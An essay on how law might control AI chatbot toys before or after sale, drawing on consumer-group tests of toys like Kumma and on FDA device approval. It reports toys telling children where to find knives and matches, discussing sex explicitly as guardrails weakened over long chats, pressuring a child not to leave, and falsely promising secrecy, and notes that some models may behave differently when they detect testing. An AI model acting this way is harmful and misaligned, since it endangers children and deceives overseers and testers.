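# Regulating Consumer AI Before or After Sale: Lessons from Children's Product Law

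## How the law controls a product before sale, after sale and after harm

Product safety law covers what a company must do before it sells a product to the public, what it must do while the product is on sale, and what it owes people the product has injured. Children's products face stricter rules, which developed in response to hazards such as lead paint and small parts. Toymakers now sell stuffed animals and small robots with AI chatbots inside, and governments must decide which of the older legal tools suit a toy whose main hazard may be what it says.

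Kumma is an AI teddy bear with a speaker inside that FoloToy ships from China for $99. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has reported on toy safety every year for four decades, bought one and talked to it. Its report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), found that the bear would hold long conversations about sex and explain where to find knives and matches. The next week OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the bear by default, said it had suspended FoloToy (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). FoloToy announced that it had stopped sales and begun a safety audit of its whole range. A later news story in the LexisNexis database reported that the company's website still offered the bear for $99, now with a chatbot from Coze, a platform of the Chinese company ByteDance. When PIRG retested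 Kumma for its 2026 report, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, but two other toys failed the same tests (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026).

A consumer group, a software supplier and the toymaker, all private bodies, took every step in that story. The law could have intervened before the toy was sold, after it was sold, or after any harm.

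### Three moments of control

Premarket control is any legal requirement that a company must meet before it may sell a product. Its strongest ordinary form is premarket approval, in which a public authority reviews evidence and must approve the product before it is sold, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for new drugs. Certification is less strict, because someone, often the maker, only checks the product against published requirements and signs a statement that it meets them. A moratorium, a temporary legal ban on a whole class of product, is also a premarket control because it prevents sale. New York's governor signed a five-year ban on chatbot toys in November 2026, and it starts at the end of February 2027, according to *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (Cluley, 2026).

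Post-market control is any legal duty or power that applies once a product is on sale. It includes recalls, duties to monitor the product and report incidents, and conduct rules, which govern how a company treats its customers and carry fines for breaches. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm a product has caused, and the people harmed enforce it by suing.

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey (2024) describes two stages of control instead of three. A central public authority writes and enforces regulation before harm, and injured people enforce liability after harm, one lawsuit at a time. A recall fits neither stage well, because it comes after the sale but, if it works, before most buyers have been harmed. The period between sale and harm matters enough to count separately for a toy that may already be in thousands of bedrooms.

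Sharkey explains in her essay why a regulator might wait until after sale to act. A regulator that sets rules before sale may know very little about a new technology, so it may get the rules wrong or keep useful products off the market. Waiting produces more evidence, though some of it will come from injuries. The prospect of lawsuits also gives makers a reason to test before they sell. For AI, Sharkey favors both strict review before sale and lawsuits afterwards, as the US already has for drugs and medical devices. Until the pre-sale rules exist, she thinks liability can fill the gap and bring information about risks into the open.

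Legislators rarely regulate a product at only one stage. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011), the Consumer Product Safety Commission's compilation of the 1972 US statute and its amendments, has sections on safety standards, banned products, certification, recalls, civil and criminal penalties, and suits for damages. The disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on each of these measures, and for which products.

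### Who does the checking

The law can require a product to be checked before sale without having the government do the checking, and for toys the government usually doesn't.

A toy must carry the CE mark before anyone may sell it in the European Union. According to the EU's *CE marking* guidance, no central EU body gives permission to use the mark. The maker assesses the product and takes responsibility for it, and a national authority may check afterwards. A European Commission leaflet explains that the maker can do the whole assessment alone if the toy fully follows harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has formally recognised) covering all its safety aspects. In the US, before a company imports or distributes a toy that falls under a children's safety rule, it must send samples to a private testing body that the CPSC recognises. Both systems are premarket control, but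 neither requires an official to see the toy before it is sold.

After sale, the CPSC can order a recall, but it generally has to hold an administrative hearing first, and the company can then challenge the order in federal court. The agency therefore usually tries to negotiate with the company, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains. Murray and colleagues call virtually all recalls voluntary.

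| Instrument | When it acts | Who checks | What it would mean for a bear like Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Before sale | A public authority | A regulator reads the maker's test evidence and must agree before the first sale |
| Certification by the maker | Before sale | The maker | The maker tests the bear against a standard and signs a declaration |
| Certification with an outside examiner | Before sale | A private laboratory or similar body | A laboratory tests samples and reports the results |
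| Moratorium | Before sale | Nobody checks the individual toy | Shops may not sell the bear, safe or unsafe, until the ban ends |
| Monitoring and incident reports | After sale | The maker, who reports to an authority | The maker collects complaints and passes on the serious ones |
| Recall | After sale | A public authority, usually in talks with the maker | The maker withdraws the bear and repairs, replaces or refunds it |
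| Conduct rules | After sale | A public authority, with the courts behind it | The maker pays a fine for mishandling recordings of a child's voice |
| Damages | After harm | A court | An injured child's family sues |

### What is inside an AI toy

Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll released in 2015, sent recordings of the child's voice over Wi-Fi to company servers, where software picked the most relevant reply from thousands of lines that writers had composed in advance. Mattel or a regulator could have read the entire script before the doll went on sale. Nobody can do this with the current talking toys, because a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, composes a new reply to whatever the child has just said.

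The rest of the toy is fairly simple, with a plush or plastic body, a microphone, a speaker and an internet link. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), a study of how young children imagine, design and test AI toys, describes how its research system works. Speech recognition turns the child's words into text. The software then sends the language model the instructions for the toy's behavior, the twelve latest messages and a running summary of earlier ones. The model produces a reply, and speech software reads it aloud.

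Those researchers host a small model themselves. The toys PIRG tested in 2025 all ran on commercially available models, though it was not always clear which. Kumma used GPT-4o by default, but an owner could pick another model on a web page. Curio, which sells a talking rocket, listed OpenAI and Perplexity AI in its fine print among the companies that might receive a child's data. The maker of the Miko 3 robot named no model on the packaging or the product page.

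Developers can easily get access to AI models. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, PIRG's testers signed up as developers with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI by giving details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what they meant to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under fifteen minutes each.

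An AI toy's guardrails are the instructions, training and filters meant to keep its outputs within set limits. Some come from the company that runs the model and some from the toymaker, and it is unclear how the two divide the work. OpenAI bars children under 13 from using its models directly, but it lets other companies put the models into toys for them, provided that those companies keep minors safe. OpenAI told PIRG that it offers these companies tools to detect harmful content and monitors for breaches of its policies. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toymakers have to use the tools, or whether they do. EU product law settles at least part of this question by making the company that sells a product under its own name responsible for all of it, including components from other suppliers.

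Almost everything that determines the toy's behaviour sits on servers, where a company can alter it after the sale. FoloToy moved Kumma from one company's chatbot to another's without changing the bear itself. The trial lawyer Madeline Pendley bases her case against AI toys on the possibility of such changes. In *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, Pendley (2026) writes that a bear a grandparent buys in November could be a substantially different product by February, and that nobody in the household might notice. She grants that a company can also make a toy safer this way, as seems to have happened with Kumma.

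Remote updates complicate control before sale, after sale and after harm. A certificate describes only the version that the examiner tested. Lawyers in product cases usually try to establish a product's condition when it left the maker's control, but the maker of a connected toy may keep control for years. Pendley would require a new safety evaluation, at the manufacturer's expense, whenever a company switches AI provider, adds conversational abilities or changes its content filter. The evaluation would have to take place before the change reaches children. The duty would cover toys already in people's homes, so it is a post-market control, but it applies the logic of premarket testing to each release.

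### How children's products got their own rules

Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1972 and created the CPSC to enforce it. The Act covered nearly every kind of consumer product and mainly controlled goods already on sale. In 2007, a series of recalls strained this system, most notably recalls of toys from China, some of which had lead paint. The agency had fewer than 500 employees and a budget of about $80 million (Mulock, 2009, *Consumer Product Safety Commission*). The House passed a reform by 424 votes to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3, and President Bush signed it in August 2008 (Congressional Research Service, *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*). For children's products, the reform shifted much of the control to before sale.

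A 1988 European directive, a law that member states carry out through their own legislation, set essential safety requirements for toys and presumed that a toy built to harmonised standards met them. A maker who departed from the standards could submit a model to an approved body for examination. The European Union's *Directive 2009/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) replaced it and makes whoever draws up the declaration of conformity, as the toy's maker, responsible for the toy's compliance. That directive's successor, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), leaves hazards from artificial intelligence to a separate law, the EU AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk and puts its heaviest duties on the high-risk ones.

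The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, regulates data collection rather than how well a toy is made. It requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. A toy that sends a child's voice to a server can fall under both COPPA and the toy safety rules.

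### Why children's products get stricter treatment

In the US, the domestic maker or importer of a general product covered by a safety rule must issue a certificate of conformity based on testing. For nearly all children's products, the CPSC also requires testing by a laboratory it has accepted, and permanent tracking information on the product and its packaging.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a children's product. The US definition covers anything designed or intended primarily for children aged 12 or younger. The CPSC weighs the product's label alongside its packaging and advertising, whether consumers commonly see it as meant for children, and the agency staff's age guidelines. The EU sets the cutoff at 14 and considers what use a parent could reasonably foresee. These tests matter for AI toys because Kumma came with no age range, and a coalition of child safety groups found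 Amazon listings that promoted toys for three-year-olds while showing an age setting of 16 to 18.

The oldest argument for strict regulation is that consumers often cannot judge risk for themselves. Congress found in 1972 that complicated products and the varying abilities of the people who use them often leave users unable to anticipate dangers and protect themselves. That finding covered all consumers, but the argument is much stronger for small children, because a warning does nothing for a child who cannot read it. Fairplay, which campaigns against AI toys, extends the argument to chatbots in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025). It says young children are trusting by nature, cannot yet tell the real from the manufactured, and may come to trust a toy as they trust a parent. How far children trust a talking toy in this way is still an open question, but the problem with warnings exists either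 way.

Children also seldom choose or pay for their toys. An adult who buys a bad kettle finds out and stops buying the brand. But Pendley's grandparent may never hear what the bear says at bedtime, and can hardly judge the toy from its box. Murray and colleagues add that shoppers often assume someone has tested the products on sale.

Children misuse toys in ways that are predictable enough to design for. EU lawmakers ask makers to consider foreseeable use as well as intended use, because children generally take less care than adults. The rules therefore limit the size of parts that a toddler might put in their mouth. Chatbot toys seem to invite other kinds of misuse. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave three of Curio's toys to eight children aged 6 to 11 over two sessions. When the toys broke down or behaved oddly, the children tested and provoked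 them, and grew steadily more adversarial. The sample was small and the children already knew the researchers, though earlier studies of robots and voice assistants found much the same thing. Toy standards address rough play through laboratory tests, such as using a machine to pull at a teddy bear's eyes as a toddler would. Children provoke chatbots with words, and laboratories have no comparable short list of provocations to test.

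## Hazards that appear only in open-ended use

A short list of tests works well for a hazard that is part of the object. US testers use a cylinder 1.25 inches across, about the size of a toddler's throat, to check toys for children under three for choking hazards. A toy fails if it, or any piece that comes off during simulated rough play, fits entirely inside. Any laboratory should get the same result on any day, and the result should hold for every toy built to the same design.

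An open-ended-use hazard is a danger that depends on how people use a product, when the possible uses are too many or take too long to test fully before sale. For example, whether a chatbot bear will tell a child where the knives are depends on what the child says, how the conversation has gone so far and which version of the model is running. It also depends on chance, because most models pick their words partly at random. Murray and colleagues noticed that the toys they tested for PIRG did not always give the same answer to the same question.

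Children use ordinary toys in unplanned ways too, but one physical test can cover many of those uses. If a bear's eye holds under a strong pull, it will hold under a weaker one. Nobody knows which question would be the equivalent test for a chatbot. A model that refuses a direct question about knives may answer it in the middle of a pirate story.

These hazards have four causes: more possible conversations than anyone could test, guardrails that weaken as a conversation goes on, changes a company makes after the sale, and harms that build up over months or years.

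### Too many possible conversations

Suppose a child chose from only 100 possible remarks at each turn. A ten-turn conversation could then go 100^10 ways, or a hundred billion billion. Real children have far more than 100 things to say, so testers can only try a sample.

For its 2025 tests, PIRG bought four toys: Kumma, Curio's Grok (a $99 stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12, unrelated to the AI model of that name), the $199 Miko 3 robot for ages 5 to 10, and Robot MINI, a $97 plastic robot. Robot MINI could not hold an internet connection long enough for a full test. The testers asked the other three where to find and how to use guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They then raised sex, illegal drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 on Curio's Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

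| Toy | Dangerous household objects | Mature topics, short conversations | Mature topics, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | Did not answer most questions, but said where to look for plastic bags | Often said it wasn't sure and changed the subject | Kept to clear limits, for example on weapons |
| Miko 3 | Did not answer most questions, but said where to find plastic bags and matches | Usually referred the user to a grown-up | Held no real conversation beyond a few prompts |
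| Kumma | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject | Discussed a wide range of sexual topics explicitly |

The two better toys handled some dangerous topics safely but not others. Miko 3 would have passed a test that asked only about knives and pills, but when asked about matches, it said they might be in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace.

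Some inputs come from the toy's own mistakes. Miko 3 starts listening when a child says "Hey Miko", but it sometimes misheard this as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and older. When one researcher told it to dance, it described a dance move from the game. Several researchers ran into the same error, once after setting up a feature meant to tune the robot to the user's voice. The robot never described the game's violence, so this did no harm. But a tester with a careful list of questions about violent games could have missed the problem, because it arose when nobody had mentioned a game.

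How hard testers should push is a matter of judgment. Murray and colleagues cite a *New York Times* reporter whose friend got another Curio toy to say where a household might keep bleach, knives, matches and guns. That took more aggressive prompting, and Murray and colleagues think it is unclear whether young children could do the same. This is a little less reassuring given that the older children Dangol and colleagues watched provoked Curio's toys more and more as the sessions went on, although those children were playing and not trying to find dangerous items.

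### Guardrails that weaken as the conversation goes on

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. Murray and colleagues add that guardrails often fail when the user approaches a forbidden topic gradually.

This may happen because a model composes each reply from all the text it receives, including the toymaker's instructions and the recent conversation. As the conversation gets longer, the instructions make up a smaller share of that text, and the model's own earlier replies act as examples for the next one. A question that would have been out of place at the start can seem like a natural next step after forty minutes.

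Kumma's behavior in 2025 fits this account. When a tester asked early in a conversation what cocaine was, the bear gave a short warning and suggested talking about something fun. In a longer session, a tester began with the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and innocent ideas for a date, then brought up the word "kink". The bear explained the term and asked about the tester's own preferences. In other exchanges lasting up to an hour, it gave more graphic detail and introduced sexual themes that the testers had not raised.

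PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask these questions the way its researchers did. The tests show what the bear would say when an adult steered it, but not how often a child would get the same answers alone. Still, I worry more about what the bear adds as the conversation escalates than about what children ask, because a child would need to supply only the first word.

Miko 3 mostly avoided the problem because it kept almost nothing from one prompt to the next. When a researcher told it that his favorite color was blue and then asked what his favorite color was, it could not answer. Its "Let's Chat" mode does retain such details for a few prompts. Murray and colleagues remark that the short memory may make the robot less engaging but limits the ways bad topics can come up. Toymakers therefore have some control over this cause, but a toy that remembers yesterday's conversation is probably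 easier to sell.

According to Daily Voice, PIRG tested seven toys in 2026 and found that the filters in two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, became less reliable as conversations continued. The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers and directions to batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags. A five-minute test might have missed some of these answers.

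### Changes after the sale

Kumma's owner could choose its AI model, so two families with identical bears could have faced different hazards. PIRG's team therefore tested more than one model. With the Mistral Large Model instead of GPT-4o, the bear explained in particular detail how to strike a match and added a reminder that matches are for grown-ups.

Fixes do not always work. FoloToy's changes to Kumma after its audit (The National, 2025) seem to have helped. Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a rigorous review after PIRG's tests that year. In 2026, PIRG found that the guardrails on Alilo's bunny broke down again, and judged that whatever fix the company had made was not enough.

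A change to a chatbot's model reaches every connected toy at once, including those that passed an earlier test. By contrast, if a toy factory switches to a cheaper paint that contains lead, the change affects only the toys it makes afterward. The toymaker may not have made the change to the chatbot, because the company that supplies the model can update it.

### Harms that take years to show

Some harms that develop slowly can still be tested for before sale. Lead can damage a child's brain and nervous system, usually without symptoms at first. But researchers have already linked lead to these effects, and US rules now limit it to 100 parts per million in children's toys and 90 in paint, which a laboratory can check in a new toy. Nobody has established a comparable limit for how attached a four-year-old can safely become to a talking toy.

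Testers can observe the features that might cause attachment. When a PIRG researcher asked Miko 3 if they could leave, the robot showed a scared expression, moved as if shaking its head and suggested another activity. It also said at one point that it would feel very sad if the user left, and it gave out "gems" for each day of play, which a child could exchange for stickers. By contrast, Curio's rocket sometimes just said goodbye.

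In *AI Toys* (2026), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, assessed the risks of Miko 3, Grem and Bondu using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It rated the overall risk "unacceptable", partly because of design features that create emotional attachment. According to Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), the group advised parents of children under 5 to avoid such toys and urged "extreme caution" for ages 6 to 13.

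A second worry is that AI toys can displace the human contact and time to play with all the senses that young children need, as Rachel Franz of Fairplay said in a statement to NPR that OPB published. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) makes a similar point with the rule of thumb that a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy, which it says AI toys often break. The idea is that a silent bear leaves the child to invent the bear's half of the conversation.

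These mechanisms are plausible, but they are not measurements of harm. Murray and colleagues say it is too early for studies that follow children over time. They also say chatbots might benefit children, citing a study in which one improved results in elementary school classes in English as a foreign language. That chatbot was a tool for a specific lesson, though, and most AI toys run on general-purpose models.

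Feedbagel's *AI Teddy Bear Recalled for Giving Children Inappropriate Advice*, a news digest, calls a Cambridge study of toys such as Gabbo the first on AI toys for young children. It reports that the researchers found limits in how the toys interact and concluded that the toys need stricter regulation. Such a study can record how a toy responds to a child. But to learn whether the toy changes how the child later makes friends, researchers would have to follow children with and without such toys for years, and by then the toys they studied would probably be off the market.

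### How many test conversations are enough

Suppose a company has sold 50,000 talking bears and each holds 20 conversations a week, for a total of one million. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, there are 100 failures every week. A family with one bear would have about 1,000 conversations a year, and roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure in that time.

Suppose a laboratory holds 3,000 test conversations before the bear goes on sale. If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in 10,000 and n at 3,000, the chance is 26%. About three times in four, the laboratory would see no failures, and the bear would then fail 100 times a week once on sale.

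A laboratory would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. In general, the number of conversations needed is about three divided by the failure rate.

| True failure rate | Failures per week in a million conversations | Chance that 3,000 tests show at least one | Clean tests needed to rule out the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
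| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3% | About 300,000 |

At ten minutes each, 30,000 conversations would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A company could run them much faster by having another program play the child and exchange text with the model. But that would not test the microphone or the speech recognition, where Miko 3's trouble with its own name began.

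The calculation also holds only if the test conversations resemble the ones children have. If the bear fails only in long conversations and the testers hold only short ones, even 30,000 clean results would provide no evidence about the failures. Testers can run far fewer tests, but only if they know which conversations are likely to fail. If one conversation in twenty is long and all the failures happen in those, the failure rate among long conversations is one in 500, and about 1,500 clean long ones would be enough.

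A clean test record is weaker evidence once the company changes the model, because the old results may no longer apply and the count of tests largely starts again. Some AI models can also recognize when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

### What testers found with little effort

PIRG's researchers found Kumma's failures without holding 30,000 conversations. If the bear had failed only once in 10,000 conversations, a tester who held twenty would have had a 0.2% chance of seeing a failure. The failures PIRG found must therefore have been common, at least for an adult who asked about the right subjects.

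In November 2026 NBC News tested a plush cat called the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, which its seller advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that the cat described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. Other toys in the same tests switched from English to Mandarin without warning or had trouble spelling "apple". Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the cat from their online stores, and Amazon later removed a number of AI toys, including some from Contixo, according to Giella (2026) in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*.

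Santa Clara University describes an earlier round of NBC tests in which a toy, when asked whether Taiwan was a country, repeatedly lowered its voice and insisted that Taiwan was part of China. At least one toy assured testers that it would not tell anyone else what they said, though its maker's policy allowed sharing conversation data with other companies.

The highest failure rate comes from Common Sense Media's assessment, in which more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children, including material on drugs, sex and risky activities (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). If a quarter of answers are bad, a tester who asks ten similar questions has about a 94% chance of getting at least one bad answer. The assessors presumably chose questions likely to cause trouble, so the rate in ordinary play may be much lower, but a maker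 could have asked the same questions.

Some of an AI toy's hazards appear only in use, but others can be found before sale. Anyone who had spent a day or two talking to the plush cat, or to Kumma as FoloToy sold it in 2025, about sex, knives and war would probably have found their hazards, so it is a poor excuse to say that these appear only in use. PIRG's results also show that makers can do better, because Curio's rocket kept to its limits on weapons in the same tests that Kumma failed, and Kumma improved within a year.

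A toy with a clean result may still be unsafe, though, because a small test finds only common failures. The PIRG and NBC tests therefore provide very little evidence about how many rare failures there are.

### Sorting the hazards

A short test, meaning one with perhaps a few dozen conversations of any length, finds the failures that come up often once someone raises the right subject. These include giving directions to knives, explaining how to light a match, and suddenly changing language. A short test also finds Kumma's sexual conversations if the testers keep talking for an hour, as well as any physical hazards in the same bear, such as loose eyes or lead in the paint.

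Rarer failures appear only across large numbers of conversations. For example, the toy might give a bad answer after an unusual series of harmless remarks, or because it misheard a child whose accent or speech differs from the testers'. A company could look for some of these failures before sale by simulating conversations in bulk. The rest will appear when tens of thousands of children are talking to the toy, and the company will learn of them only if it has a way to detect them. Any new version of the model can introduce more failures, either rare ones or ones that a short test would catch.

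Researchers would have to follow children's development for years to learn whether the toys harm them through attachment or lost human contact, or help some of them learn. More test conversations would not settle this. But a tester can find out in a minute whether a robot objects when a child wants to go and play with friends, so a regulator could set a rule about that behavior long before anyone has measured its effects.

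## Premarket approval by a regulator

A day or two of conversation before sale would have exposed many of the failures in AI toys. Premarket approval would require the company to hold those conversations and an official to judge the results. Under this system, a product stays off the market until a public authority approves it. The maker has to prove that the product is safe, so the authority can block it without proving that it is dangerous.

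Registration requires much less than approval: a company tells the authority who it is and what it sells, and may then sell it without anyone judging the product. A maker who seeks certification knows the requirements in advance and can expect to sell a product that meets them, whereas an approving authority can refuse a product because of a danger that no published requirement anticipated. This discretion would be useful for a talking toy, because there is no settled list of what to test, but it worries companies, which cannot be sure in advance what evidence will be enough. A retailer can screen products itself, as Amazon has begun to do for AI toys, but only the law can keep a product off the whole market.

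The US medical device system is a good example of premarket approval because one agency runs a strict route, a lighter route and a process for approving software changes in advance.

### The full route and the lighter one

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and exempts most of the lowest class from review before sale. The highest, Class III, contains devices that sustain life, are very important for preventing impairment of health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of injury. The FDA's *PMA Approvals* adds that too little is known about these devices for general rules or performance standards to give reasonable assurance of safety. This lack of knowledge is a reason to regulate them more strictly.

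The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes the full approval process that makers of Class III devices must usually go through. The agency refuses to consider an application if required parts are missing. Reviewers then read the laboratory studies, which cover properties such as toxicity and wear, and the studies in patients. The application must include study protocols, adverse reactions, device failures, patient complaints and tabulated data on every person who took part. The FDA approves the device only if it finds enough valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

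Most devices that need review can take a lighter route, which the FDA calls clearance, or 510(k) after a section of the statute. The maker compares the new device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The agency usually decides within 90 days and does not typically inspect the factory first. In a second essay, *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) gives average review times of 20 hours for clearance and 1,200 for full approval.

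A new device need only be as safe as its predicate, so a weak predicate can let in other weak devices. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* reports that the agency has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates since 1976, 1,477 of them since 2012. It also reports that fewer than 2% of cleared devices a year are recalled in the two most serious categories. That rate is somewhat reassuring, but a device may stay in use for many years, and a company can recall it only for a fault someone has noticed.

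A new type of device with no predicate can take a third route, called De Novo, if its risk is low to moderate. In 2018 the FDA used this route to authorize its first autonomous AI diagnostic device, a software program called IDx-DR that looks for diabetic eye disease.

### Approving changes before they happen

Both routes suit products that don't change. Under clearance, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, and the maker initially decides whether a change meets that standard. At first, the only AI devices the FDA approved had "locked" algorithms, whose code and outputs did not change with use. In December 2022, Congress let the agency approve a plan for future changes along with the device.

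The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for such a plan, and an August 2025 update keeps them. The maker first describes each change it intends to make. It then gives a protocol for each one, covering the data, the retraining, the tests, the scores the new version must reach and how users will receive it. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release any listed change that passes its tests without asking again, and keeps the records.

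The FDA recommends that the plan include only a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the intended use has to stay the same. A maker who departs from the plan will probably need a new review, and selling the altered device without one can lead to seizure or a court order. The plan can cover updates that software makes automatically, though the FDA suggests that makers set boundaries for them. To guard against gradual decline, another company that uses the device as a predicate has to compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

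### What approval misses

Regulators learn much less about a medicine from trials than from years of ordinary use. A 2017 *JAMA* study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living sources) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% had a safety event after approval, as Brennan (2017) reported in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs*. These roughly 71 medicines had 123 events: 59 safety communications, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and three withdrawals.

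The figure of a third is correct, but only about 1.4% of the medicines were withdrawn. Most of the others in that third stayed on sale with better warnings, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. The study also could not count the dangerous drugs that the FDA rejected, or that companies dropped because they expected a rejection.

The small size and short length of trials explain much of the gap. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers noted that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the same arithmetic as for test conversations, a trial of 1,000 patients in which no one suffers a given harm can rule out only rates above about one in 330. Sharkey adds that the people who later take a drug are far more diverse than those in its trials.

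Downing and colleagues found higher rates of later safety events among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its deadline or through accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs with promising early evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that took this route from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, with a median time to the first of 2.2 years. The 69% is not comparable with the 32%, because it includes a milder kind of label warning and cancer drugs are often toxic. But both studies are consistent with the idea that a regulator that requires less evidence before sale will discover more safety problems afterwards.

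A trial of a few months could not show how an AI toy affects a child's friendships years later. When a problem emerges with an approved drug, the usual remedy is a stronger warning, which would do little for a four-year-old. However, a toymaker can change the software in every toy it has sold overnight, while a drug company cannot change pills that people already have at home.

### The two errors

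A regulator that controls entry to the market can approve a bad product or hold back a good one. A patient injured by an approved drug can often name the drug and complain to a newspaper, but someone who dies while a useful drug is under review may never have heard of it. The public therefore blames officials more for approving bad drugs than for delaying good ones, which gives officials a reason to be too cautious. The FDA itself warns that more oversight than a device needs can delay patients' access, add costs and divert its staff from riskier devices.

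If a regulator approves a bad AI toy, the harm falls on the children who play with it, who had no say in buying it. Delaying a good toy mainly hurts companies and the children who get it a year later than they might have. Waiting for a toy is a small loss compared with waiting for a cancer drug, so the classic complaint that the FDA is too cautious has less force here. It still has some, because a talking toy might help a child who is learning a language or has trouble speaking. Application costs would also fall hardest on small makers and could leave the market to a few large ones.

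Approving an unsafe product can do more harm if people rely too much on the approval. Parents might stop supervising children who play with a government-approved toy. For medical devices, full approval also shields makers from most lawsuits under state law, so the review has to be good enough to justify that protection.

### Proposals for AI

*An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before sale, once their makers had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended use and that measures were in place to prevent harmful misuse. Later proposals focused on the companies that build large models. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability. The same year, Senators Richard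 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses.

The FDA is still working out how to judge generative AI, which composes text or images. It had authorized 692 AI-enabled devices by October 2023, according to Sharkey, and none used a large language model or any other generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's proposal to rate a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the approach but wants refinements. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that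 patients, health care providers and device companies sent in hundreds of comments. A chatbot bear would probably rate high for independence, since it often talks to a child with no adult in the room. Its wrong outputs could range from misspelling a word to explaining how to light a match.

The FDA may be relaxing its own premarket requirements. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a news digest and weak source, describes a federal pilot that lets developers provide medical AI to patients first and prove its safety later.

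No US agency is ready to approve what toys say in conversation. *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) told three senators in February 2026 that it is neither equipped nor authorized to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. Congress would have to give the CPSC a wider mandate or find another regulator.

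Maryland delegates proposed a state law instead. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would require a "child artificial intelligence safety assessment" before anyone sells an AI toy in the state. The manufacturer would describe the foreseeable risks and how it plans to reduce them, and would repeat the assessment every year and after any significant change to the toy's AI features. The bill would also ban any toy that produces sexual, violent or emotionally manipulative content. Each violation could cost up to $50,000 and would bring a mandatory recall.

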